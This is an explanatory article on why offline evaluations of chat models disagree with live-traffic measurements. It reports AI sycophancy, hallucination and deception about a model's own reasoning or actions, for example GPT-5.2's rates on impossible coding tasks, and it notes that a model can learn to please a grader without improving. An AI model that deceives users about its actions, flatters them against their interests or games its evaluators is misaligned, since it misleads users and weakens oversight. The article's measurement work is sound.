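# Why offline behavioral evaluations and live-traffic metrics disagree for language models

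## What offline evaluations and live metrics each measure

Before a company replaces the language model in a chat product, it wants to know how often the new model will behave badly, and afterward it wants to know how often it does. An *offline evaluation* measures a model's answers to a fixed set of inputs, without any users. A *live-traffic metric* is any number the company computes from real users' conversations with the deployed product. Both can be called a "sycophancy rate" and still give very different results, because the offline evaluation averages over the fixed inputs and the live-traffic metric averages over users' conversations.

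Sycophancy is the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of the truth or of the user's own interests. For example, a user writes that they are about to put their savings into a friend's restaurant without having seen the accounts, and the model praises their courage. Besides flattery, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. A hallucination is a false statement of fact that the model presents as true. For example, a user asks when a minor composer died, and the model answers "1847" without any reliable information about it. A *grader*, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an answer is sycophantic or contains a hallucination. In large measurements, the grader is usually another language model following written instructions.

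### Where the numbers come from

Offline evaluations differ mainly in where their inputs come from. A *benchmark* is a standard test that anyone can rerun, such as SimpleQA, a collection of fact-seeking questions with short answers. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but their questions are not a sample of what people type into a chatbot.

A *challenge set* collects prompts that are likely to make models fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a set of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be far higher than in production. A *production-like set* is meant to match the prompt mix, which is the proportion of each kind of request in live traffic. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations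 and had a grader with web access check the answers for factual errors. The chart of the results is captioned "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic", which could be mistaken for a live measurement, but the evaluation was offline.

In hands-on testing, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", experts who know how the model should behave spend time talking to it. This fits the definition of an offline evaluation only loosely, because the testers improvise the inputs and don't produce a rate. It is useful for catching problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

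Live traffic yields two kinds of measurement that people often confuse. *Live prevalence* is the share of sampled real responses (or conversations, or users) in which a grader finds the behavior. *User-reaction metrics* record what users do or say they like, such as thumbs up or down, choices between two answers side by side, and return visits. Both can come from the same A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. One can improve while the other worsens. A sycophantic answer that pleases its reader can raise both the thumbs-up count and the prevalence of sycophancy. Before OpenAI launched the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which it reversed within days, it had favorable user reactions but no measure of sycophancy.

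### Two averages and the gap between them

Write *x* for a conversation prefix, which is everything in a conversation up to the point where the model must give its next response. In a one-question test, *x* is just the question. Write *y* for the response and *g(x, y)* for the grade: 1 if the grader finds the behavior, 0 if not, or something in between if the grader scores degrees. The offline result for a model *m* is then

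Offline(*m*) = average of *g(x, y)*, with *x* drawn from *Q* and *y* written by *m* alone,

where *Q* is the distribution of the test's inputs. With *h* for the grader that marks live responses, live prevalence is

Live(*m*) = average of *h(x, y)*, with *x* drawn from *P(m)* and *y* written by the whole product containing *m*.

The product consists of the model and the components the company adds to it, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), memory of earlier chats, web search, and filters that block some answers. In GPT-5's case, it also included a router that picks which of several models replies. The live distribution is written *P(m)* because it depends on the model. From the second turn onward, the prefix contains the model's own earlier answers and the user's reactions to them, and a user who finds a model useless for medical questions will stop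 asking it medical questions. *Q* is meant to stay the same when the model changes.

The two formulas differ in their prompts, in the product, in the conversation history and in the grader, so one can walk from one average to the other by changing a single ingredient at a time. Start from the offline result, R₀. Replace the test's prompts with a sample of what users ask, and call the new rate R₁. Put the product around the model (R₂). Let the conversations run, so that the histories are those which this model and its users produce together (R₃). Swap the test's grader for the live one, and the rate is live prevalence, R₄. Then

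Live − Offline = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃).

Apart from sampling noise, the terms add up exactly to the gap, but the size of each term depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the bare model fails on 20% of prompts in a challenge set and 1% of live prompts, and the product's filters catch half of all failures whatever the prompt. Changing the prompts first removes 19 percentage points, and the filters then remove another 0.5. Adding the filters first removes 10 points, and changing the prompts then removes 9.5. The product therefore accounts for either 0.5 or 10 points of the gap, depending on the order, and both answers are correct.

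In this example, the prompts divide the rate by 20 and the filters divide it by 2 in either order, which is a decent reason to report such effects as factors. But this works only because the imaginary filters are equally good on every kind of prompt. If a filter caught only answers about self-harm, its effect would depend on the prompt mix, and the factors would change with the order too.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studies forecasts made by replaying old conversations through a new model. It separates the error due to an unrealistic test environment from the error due to users changing their prompts.

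### Level, direction and ranking

When people say a test "does not match live traffic," they may mean that the *level* of a rate differs, as when the same model fails 18% of the time in the test and far less often in use. They may mean that the *direction* of a change differs, as when the test shows a new model is better than the old one and live traffic shows it is worse. Or they may mean that the *ranking* of several models differs, even if only one pair is swapped.

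Challenge sets deliberately use difficult prompts, so their failure rates overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.822 for avoiding harassment on difficult prompts, a failure rate of 17.8%. On prompts representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated a failure rate of about 0.056% of conversation turns. The first rate is about 320 times the second, and OpenAI expected the rate in the product to be lower still because it has safeguards beyond the model itself.

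The harder test can still be useful. If every model's live failure rate were 1/320 of its rate on the test, the test would correctly predict how models rank in use, and the direction and percentage size of any change between them. To predict only direction and ranking, it is enough that a model with a higher rate on the test also has a higher rate in use. The older test set for disallowed content that OpenAI was phasing out when it released GPT-5 had the opposite fault. Recent models passed it almost every time, so its failure rates were near zero, as live rates tend to be, but it could no longer show whether a new model was an improvement.

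OpenAI similarly distinguishes "directional accuracy" from "rate calibration" and treats calibration as the stricter standard. It usually is, but well-calibrated estimates may still get the direction of a small change wrong. If the true rate falls from 1.0% to 0.9%, two estimates that are each within 20% of the truth can easily show a rise.

Rankings are harder to check from published figures because developers revise their policies, graders and datasets between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with older scores that are not in the same table. A ranking of models compiled from different system cards partly reflects differences between the graders.

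### The GPT-5 figures

In August 2025, OpenAI published both offline and live measurements of sycophancy. They compared gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT, with the most recent version of GPT-4o.

| Measurement of sycophancy | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
| Live prevalence, free users | not given | not given | −69% |
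| Live prevalence, paid users | not given | not given | −75% |

The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could elicit a bad response. For the live figures, OpenAI graded a random sample of assistant responses from early A/B tests.

The levels of sycophancy cannot be compared. The 0.145 is an average score on messages picked partly because they invite sycophancy, so it does not mean that 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers in ChatGPT were sycophantic. The 69% fall does not show how common sycophantic answers were, since it could be a fall from 10% of answers to 3.1% or from 0.1% to 0.031%.

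The percentages can be compared because division removes the unit. Let *a* and *b* be the live rates of the old and the new model, and suppose the test's messages draw sycophancy *k* times as often as live prefixes do. Then the fall on the test is

(*ka* − *kb*) / *ka* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*,

and *k* has dropped out. The assumption doing the work is that *k* is the same for both models. Anything that adds to the rate, where *k* multiplies it, will not cancel. If the live grader wrongly flags about 0.5% of all responses, a true fall from 1.0% to 0.3% shows up as a fall from 1.5% to 0.8%, which is 47% instead of 70%.

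When compared as ratios, the offline and live results agree well. After the change of model, the offline score fell to about 36% of its previous value, while the live rate fell to 31% for free users and 25% for paid users. A forecast based on the offline ratio would have overestimated the live rate by a factor of about 1.2 for free users and 1.4 for paid users.

This is only one comparison, however, and OpenAI called the live figures preliminary and gave no error bars. The difference between free and paid users may be noise. If it is real, the same change of model affected the two groups differently, and no single offline percentage could have matched both. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which is normally a reason to distrust an offline score, since a model can learn to score well with a grader without improving much otherwise. Here, sycophancy fell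 more in live traffic than offline, which is reassuring, but less so if a similar grader scored the live responses. The larger gpt-5-thinking scored best offline, at 0.040, but has no live figure, so its offline rank can't be checked against live traffic.

Even among offline tests, the measured drop in hallucination depends a good deal on the mix of prompts and the unit counted. Between the same two models, the share of factual claims containing an error fell by 26% on production-like prompts, and the share of responses with at least one major error fell by 44%. On SimpleQA without web access, the hallucination rate fell by 10%, from 0.52 to 0.47. On all three measures, gpt-5-main hallucinated less.

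### Later cases, and some real conflicts

Offline and production results matched less closely two months later. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an October update of GPT-5 with the August version, both offline, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area, and in production. The offline columns below show the published compliance scores as failure rates.

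| Area | Offline failures, before and after | Offline fall | Live fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The offline test and the live metrics both show improvement in every area, but in two areas the test shows a much larger one. For psychosis and mania, 11% of the offline failures remained, compared with 35% of the live ones. This may be because OpenAI chose test cases that models were likely to fail, where a fix can reduce failures the most. The close match on self-harm may be partly luck, because the live figure reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model.

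In December 2025, some offline evaluations of GPT-5.2 showed more deception than for its predecessor, while live traffic showed less. Deception here means that an answer misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the live rate in pre-release A/B traffic was 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate also fell, from 11.8% to 5.4%, on prompts resembling traffic that had drawn deception before. But it rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on coding tasks designed to be impossible, and from 34.3% to 88.8% on questions about missing images that set strict rules for the form of the answer.

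These results are compatible because a live average weights each situation by how often it occurs, and presumably few people ask about an absent image while insisting on a single-integer answer. OpenAI attributed part of the image result to the model following such format rules too strictly, and considered some of the coding failures arguably benign. Still, the live average would be worse if the product drew more users with tasks like those the model failed.

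Offline and online results have disagreed more persistently on self-harm. In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reported worse offline results than for GPT-5.2 Instant but no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a similar disagreement on emotional reliance, although the offline decline was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for an update to ChatGPT's models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in conversations with simulated, adversarial users, while online experiments again showed no increase. Each time, OpenAI said it would "investigate the disparities".

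The simulated users press the model harder than most real users would, so the test may overstate the regression. The live result is also weak evidence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or about 50 messages in a random sample of 100,000. If the failure rate on those messages doubled from 4% to 8%, the sample would contain two more bad answers. OpenAI published neither a sample size nor an upper limit for the increase it could have missed. Without one of these, "no increase" does not rule out the regression seen in the offline test.

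## Test prompts and the prompts users send

Replacing a test's prompts with the ones users send can change a model's failure rate more than a hundredfold, and it can turn an apparent improvement into a decline. Part of this effect appears in live traffic alone, because a live rate also depends on which conversations it includes.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the roughly 38,000 conversations (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. An automatic grader marked whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by dropping a sound position when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

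The grader marked 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The product and grader were the same throughout, so the differences must come from what people asked Claude about and how they argued their side, unless the grader was stricter on some subjects than others. Anthropic checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

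Sycophantic guidance makes up about 0.5% of all Claude conversations (9% of the 6% that involve personal guidance). This is a lower limit on the overall rate of sycophancy, because it leaves out sycophancy about essays, code and everything else that isn't personal guidance.

### How the mix changes a result

Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations. At a rate of 25%, they contribute 0.12 × 25 = 3 of the 9 percentage points. The remaining 6 points come from the other 88% of conversations, so their average rate is 6 / 0.88, or about 6.8%.

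Now take a test set in which half the prompts are about relationships and the other half are drawn from the other subjects in their usual proportions. The same model, marked by the same grader, would score

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 6.8% = 15.9%,

compared with 9% in live traffic. A team could easily end up with such a test. Anthropic chose relationships as the focus of its training against sycophancy because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, and a team working on that problem will naturally collect prompts about relationships.

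The mix also affects how large an improvement appears. Suppose a new model is sycophantic half as often on relationships and unchanged elsewhere. The live rate falls from 9% to 7.5%, a 17% reduction, while the test rate falls from 15.9% to 9.7%, a 39% reduction. The overall percentage reduction is an average of the reductions in each category, weighted by each category's share of the old model's failures. Relationships account for a third of those failures in live traffic and 79% in the test.

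Suppose instead that the new model improves in this way on relationships but gets worse elsewhere, from 6.8% to 9%. The test result still falls, to about 10.8%, but the live rate rises to 9.4%. Both measurements are correct, and a larger sample would only confirm that they disagree.

### Reweighting by category

If the evaluator knows how common each kind of request is in live traffic, some of this can be repaired. Let *r*ₖ be the model's failure rate on test prompts in category *k*, *q*ₖ the category's share of the test set, and *p*ₖ its share of live traffic. The plain test result is the sum of *q*ₖ*r*ₖ over all categories. The reweighted result is

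Reweighted rate = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ.

This is the same as counting each answer in category *k* as *p*ₖ/*q*ₖ answers. In the example, every relationship answer counts as 0.12/0.5 = 0.24 of an answer and every other answer as 0.88/0.5 = 1.76, which brings the 15.9% back to 9%. Pollsters do the same when pensioners are overrepresented in a sample. The live shares can come from a classifier that uses only users' requests, so an evaluator can have them before the new model has answered any users.

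Reweighting assumes that, within a category, test prompts make the model fail as often as live prompts do, which is doubtful when the test prompts were picked for difficulty. A test's "relationships" category may consist of furious one-sided accounts of a breakup, while the live category also includes people wondering what to give their wife for an anniversary. Reweighting corrects the share of relationship prompts but not their difficulty. Finer categories help, but each one holds fewer prompts. Health and wellness made up 27% of Anthropic's guidance conversations. If a test has 20 health prompts, one extra failure raises that category's failure rate by 5 percentage points and the reweighted total by 0.27 × 5, or about 1.4 points.

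Reweighting can't correct for kinds of request missing from the test set, because there are no answers to weight. Suppose spirituality makes up 5% of guidance conversations. (Anthropic's figures imply that its share is below about 8%, since a larger share would have produced more sycophantic conversations than relationships did.) A test with no spiritual questions would then give a reweighted sycophancy rate of about 7.5%, when the true rate is 9%.

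Evaluators can still put limits on the live rate. If a share *u* of live traffic is of kinds missing from the test, and *R* is the reweighted rate for the rest, the live rate must lie between (1 − *u*)*R* and (1 − *u*)*R* + *u*. With *u* at 5% and *R* at 7.5%, the range is 7.1% to 12.1%, which is still informative. The limits are useless for rare behaviors. If 1% of traffic is unlike anything in the test, the upper limit is at least 1,000 failures per 100,000 responses, while the live rates of disallowed content in ChatGPT are mostly below 100 per 100,000.

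### Challenge sets against live rates

Those live rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues on OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations through a new model. It compares the company's challenge sets with live prevalence for four successive "Thinking" models in ChatGPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The challenge prompts are real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The live rates are violations per 100,000 model turns. The table shows the challenge-set results and live rates for the last change of model, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. "Wrongdoing" means helping with illegal conduct, and "violence" means graphic depictions of violence.

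| Disallowed content | Failures on challenge set | Live failures per 100,000 turns | Challenge rate ÷ live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1% to 16.9% | 11.4 to 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 | 351 |
| Harassment | 19.0% to 21.0% | 56.0 to 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% to 3.4% | 7.2 to 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 | 182 |
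| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 | 146 |
| Other sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 88.7 to 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0 |

No single divisor converts challenge rates into live rates. The ratio for harassment, 331, is close to the figure of about 320 given earlier for GPT-5.5, but dividing every challenge rate by 331 would understate the live failure rate for sexual content about fivefold and overstate the rate for violence nearly fourfold. For two categories no divisor would work, because GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenge prompts and still failed in live use.

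The ratio also varies between models within a category. For hate, it was about 1,030 with GPT-5, 420 with GPT-5.1, 118 with GPT-5.2 and 146 with GPT-5.4. It fell by a factor of almost nine between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so percentage changes on this challenge set did not match those in live traffic.

These ratios reflect every difference between the test and the product, and replay gives a rough estimate of how much is due to the prompts. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer ordinary prompts taken from GPT-5.2's live traffic, the rate of hate was 25 per 100,000. Going from challenge prompts to ordinary ones divides the rate by about 227, from 5,700 to 25. The remaining differences multiply it by about 1.6, to the live rate of 39. For sexual content, the two factors are 73 and 1.2. The split is approximate because the switch to ordinary prompts also brings in some of ChatGPT's environment,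 but nearly all of the gap in level comes from the choice of prompts.

Violent wrongdoing is the most awkward case for anyone who relies on a challenge set for the direction of a change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate rose on the challenge set and fell in live traffic. The two had also moved in opposite directions at both earlier changes of model:

| Change of model | Violent wrongdoing, challenge set | Violent wrongdoing, live per 100,000 turns |
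|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |

Some of this may be chance. On a set of 1,000 prompts, a rise from 2.1% to 2.9% would mean eight more failures, which could easily happen without any change in the model. The last drop in the live violation rate is harder to attribute to chance, since there were roughly 50 violations in 200,000 conversations before it and 110 in 700,000 after.

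Across nine categories and three model changes, the challenge sets correctly predicted the direction of change in the live rate in 16 of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right in 7, about the same as chance. This slightly understates their accuracy, because three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero and the set gave no prediction.

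Even with a more careful conversion, the challenge sets did not reliably predict live rates. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each category, relating the three earlier models' challenge rates to their live rates, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. The prediction for violence was close, at 12.1 per 100,000 against an actual 13.7. The predictions were too low for hate (18.6 against an actual 39.0) and non-violent wrongdoing (0.7 against 11.4). The curve for violent wrongdoing slopes downward, so a worse test result predicts a better live result, but a slope fitted to only three points is unreliable.

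### Why prompts chosen for past failures mislead

A test set built from old models' failures has few of the prompts those models handled well, so if a new model starts failing on such prompts, the results will barely change. Developers also work on the failures they know about, so a score of zero on non-violent wrongdoing may mean that GPT-5.4 no longer makes the recorded mistakes, while live users keep finding others.

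Selecting prompts this way also biases the comparison against the model that supplied the failures. If two models each fail on 1% of live prompts, but on different ones, the first will fail constantly on a challenge set made from its own failures and the second almost never, although users would find them equally reliable. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra, and OpenAI describes their lower scores as expected because the attacks in the test had been aimed at past GPT models.

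Anthropic tested its next models in a similar way. It took real guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test measures how well a model recovers after a sycophantic start, under what Anthropic calls "deliberately adverse conditions". Most live conversations don't begin that way, so the result doesn't imply that the 25% rate in live traffic would also halve.

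Challenge sets are still useful because they give the developer enough failures to study. Self-harm failures occurred in about 4 of every 100,000 live turns with GPT-5.4, so a random sample of 10,000 turns would probably contain none.

### Hallucination on three sets of prompts

Hallucination tests agree better on whether a new model improved, but they differ on how much. Their estimates already varied for gpt-5-main, and they vary far more for OpenAI's reasoning models. When gpt-5-thinking replaced o3 in August 2025, OpenAI compared the two on several sets of prompts.

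| Prompts | Web access | What OpenAI counted | Fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | no | wrong answers | 13% (0.46 to 0.40) |
| LongFact and FActScore | tested with and without | false claims | more than 80% |
| Production-like prompts | yes | false claims | 65% |
| Production-like prompts | yes | responses with a major error | 78% |

Without web access, a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a SimpleQA question can avoid an error only by declining to answer. In the published scores, o3 was right on 54% of the questions and wrong on 46%, so it almost always answered. gpt-5-thinking was right on 55% and wrong on 40%, which leaves about 5% unanswered. The error rate fell by six points, about five from declining to answer and one from more correct answers.

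Declining to answer more questions can greatly reduce a model's error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini left 1% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% unanswered and got 26% wrong. The newer model's error rate was about two-thirds lower, even though it gave slightly fewer correct answers, 22% compared with 24%.

LongFact and FActScore both use open-ended prompts. LongFact consists of model-written questions that call for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI graded each answer by having o3 list the factual claims in it and check them on the web in batches of ten. A model writing a biography can leave out a detail it is likely to get wrong, such as a date of birth, which lowers the share of false claims even if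 the biography doesn't mention the gap. OpenAI also says it focused on complex, open-ended questions when it trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less, so the largest gain came on the kind of prompt the training targeted.

Web access can't be the main reason for the contrast with SimpleQA, because the more than fivefold fall on open-ended prompts also appeared without a browsing tool. The form of the question and the counting of individual claims are more likely explanations.

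The 65% figure from production-like prompts is the best of these for estimating how many fewer false claims users would see. A reader would have expected almost no improvement after seeing only the SimpleQA result, and too much after seeing only the biography result.

The levels are even further apart. OpenAI again used production-like prompts for the GPT-5.2 card, which lists false-claim rates of about 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to the news site Aigazine. GPT-5 Thinking had been wrong 40% of the time on SimpleQA. Both figures for GPT-5 Thinking can be correct because most of what people ask ChatGPT is easier than SimpleQA, a long answer contains many safe claims, and the production-like test allowed web searches.

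More recent cards use the user-flagged conversations mentioned earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error in them and how often it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on flagged cases. Users can only flag errors they notice. A wrong date in an answer about the user's home town has a good chance of being flagged, while a plausible falsehood about an unfamiliar drug probably won't be.

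Testing on known failures doesn't always exaggerate progress. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant compared with GPT-5.3 Instant. Hallucinated claims fell by 52.5% on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, while inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged. The improvement was smaller on the flagged conversations, perhaps because they contain questions that remain hard for any model.

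### Drift in live traffic

A test set that matches live traffic today will match it less well in six months. People ask about taxes in spring and essays in term time, and a news event or a new feature can bring in requests that were rare before. A live rate is also an average over a particular period and group of users. The live figures from Williams and colleagues exclude business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

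The researchers compared weekly rates within a single deployment to see how much they move when the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next. But replacing the model made the bigger difference in the quarter of categories with the largest variation. So if the rate of some behavior is 30% higher the month after a launch, the new model may not be the cause.

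Changing requests are only one possible cause of the weekly movement. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in service, which may explain part of what looks like drift among users. Random noise is another cause. The paper's sample for GPT-5 has about 200,000 conversations from almost 14 weeks, or some 15,000 a week. At a rate of 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, that would yield about one failure a week, and a week with two would look like a doubling. If the weekly rates rest on samples like this, chance alone would make them vary far more than averages over a whole deployment.

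Replay allows a cleaner measurement because the model and its surroundings can stay fixed while only the conversations change. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversation prefixes from GPT-5.2's period and from its own period. Across the 20 behaviors they tracked, the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. This difference includes changes in what users asked and in the earlier answers, which a different model had written.

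A factor of 2.5 is much smaller than the factor of 227 for hate between challenge prompts and ordinary ones, but it is larger than most changes between successive models. The researchers drew their prompts from a long stretch of past traffic and later concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better. Much older conversations, from a public collection made in 2023 and 2024, gave less accurate forecasts.

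## The product around the model

Even a test with the right prompts can misestimate how often a behavior occurs in live traffic, because evaluators usually send the prompts to the model alone. Most use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and receive its answer. Someone who types the same words into ChatGPT gets an answer from the whole product, and several of its parts can change how the model behaves.

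An instruction in the system prompt to be warm may make the model flatter more, and an instruction to be brief may make it leave out a necessary caveat. Memory, or a profile in which users describe themselves, may supply the model with a user's views on a topic before the user asks about it. Web search and other tools can replace a guess with a fact, or with an error from a bad page. Safety filters lower the live rate of harmful content without changing the model, and a router may send the question to a different model from the one the evaluator tested.

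Two servers can run the same model and give answers of different quality because one has a bug or rounds its numbers more coarsely. The company can also change the model or any other part of the product without announcing it, and a test run before the change then measures a different product from the one people now use. Even when a company replays old conversations itself, it reproduces the original conditions imperfectly.

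### The same prompts in 800 accounts

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. They compared these answers with those from repeated API calls to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like.

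On all nine, the answers varied more between accounts than between API calls. The recommended companies included Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. An API test can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of how often a product gives a particular answer. These aren't failure rates, though, since a list without Tesla is no worse than one with it.

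The other four prompts were benchmark questions: two from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and two from ETHICS, in which the model judges whether an action is acceptable. On one MMLU question, users collectively received all four possible answers, including some the model never gave through the API. But the researchers picked these four questions because the model's answers already varied offline, so the effect is probably smaller on a typical benchmark question.

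To test how personalization might affect a whole benchmark, researchers ran 514 MMLU questions for simulated users, ten at a time. For some users, they placed a real conversation from a public collection before each question. Others had an invented profile, such as a mayor working on public health. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated API runs, and for Gemini every simulated user's score was below every API score. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and the researchers conclude that personalization could completely reorder such rankings.

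This is plausible for one user's experience but less so for a live average, because individual ups and downs largely cancel over many users. The average moves only if personalization shifts most users the same way, as it seems to for Gemini. The ranking of models changes only if personalization shifts some models' averages more than others.

On the recommendation prompts, the invented profiles tended to produce even more variety than real accounts. They are an easy way to make a test less uniform, but an evaluator would need field data to know how much variety is realistic.

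The accounts may also have been more personalized than usual, because ChatGPT users in the survey were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their profile. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Both models are now old, and the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of the system prompt or other parts of the product.

### ChatGPT through the API and on the website

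In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues made a similar comparison for conversations in which a chatbot might encourage a delusion. They gave 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and secret signs in everyday noise, to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through the API and on ChatGPT's website. This made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played an impressionable user, and research assistants pasted its messages into the website by hand.

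Two assistants graded every response for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They gave each instance of a behavior 1 to 3 points depending on its strength, and one response could contain several instances.

| Average points per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
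|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o's negative score was 1.7 times as high through the API as on the website, and more than half of the difference came from reinforcing delusions. Sycophancy, which the graders defined narrowly as overt praise, differed by only 0.32 points, which could easily be chance. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website, but the gap of 0.31 points is smaller than the standard error of either score. GPT-5 was a large improvement in both settings, with 85% less negative behavior than GPT-4o through the API and 69% less on the website.

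OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, so the differences for GPT-4o probably come from what surrounds the model. One possible cause is routing. OpenAI had announced that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and the researchers saw no indication that this happens through the API. Routing would fit the largest difference they found, which was that GPT-4o's score for suggesting outside help was 40 times as high on the website as through the API.

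The gap between the API and the website also changed during the conversation. Through the API, GPT-4o escalated and reinforced delusions from the start. On the website it did so less at first, but after turn 15 the levels were about the same. A five-turn test would therefore have shown a larger effect of the interface than a 20-turn test. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar overall scores for suggesting help, but GPT-4o's score peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's rose until near the end, when the simulated user was presumably deeper in the delusion.

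The same API model can behave differently two months later. SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied the opening messages, had tested GPT-5 through the same API endpoint in mid-August 2025. On these 14 prompts, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, with the same model grading both rounds, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's behavior hardly changed. OpenAI updated GPT-5's handling of sensitive conversations that October, which may explain the difference. An unannounced update between an API run and a website run would look like an effect of the interface.

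The exact ratios deserve little weight because each combination had only 14 conversations and nobody had calibrated the simulated user against real users. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for positive and negative behavior overall and 0.21 for sycophancy, but the main results held with either grader's scores. The researchers ran the website conversations as temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so they could not test the effect of memory.

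### Memory and personal history

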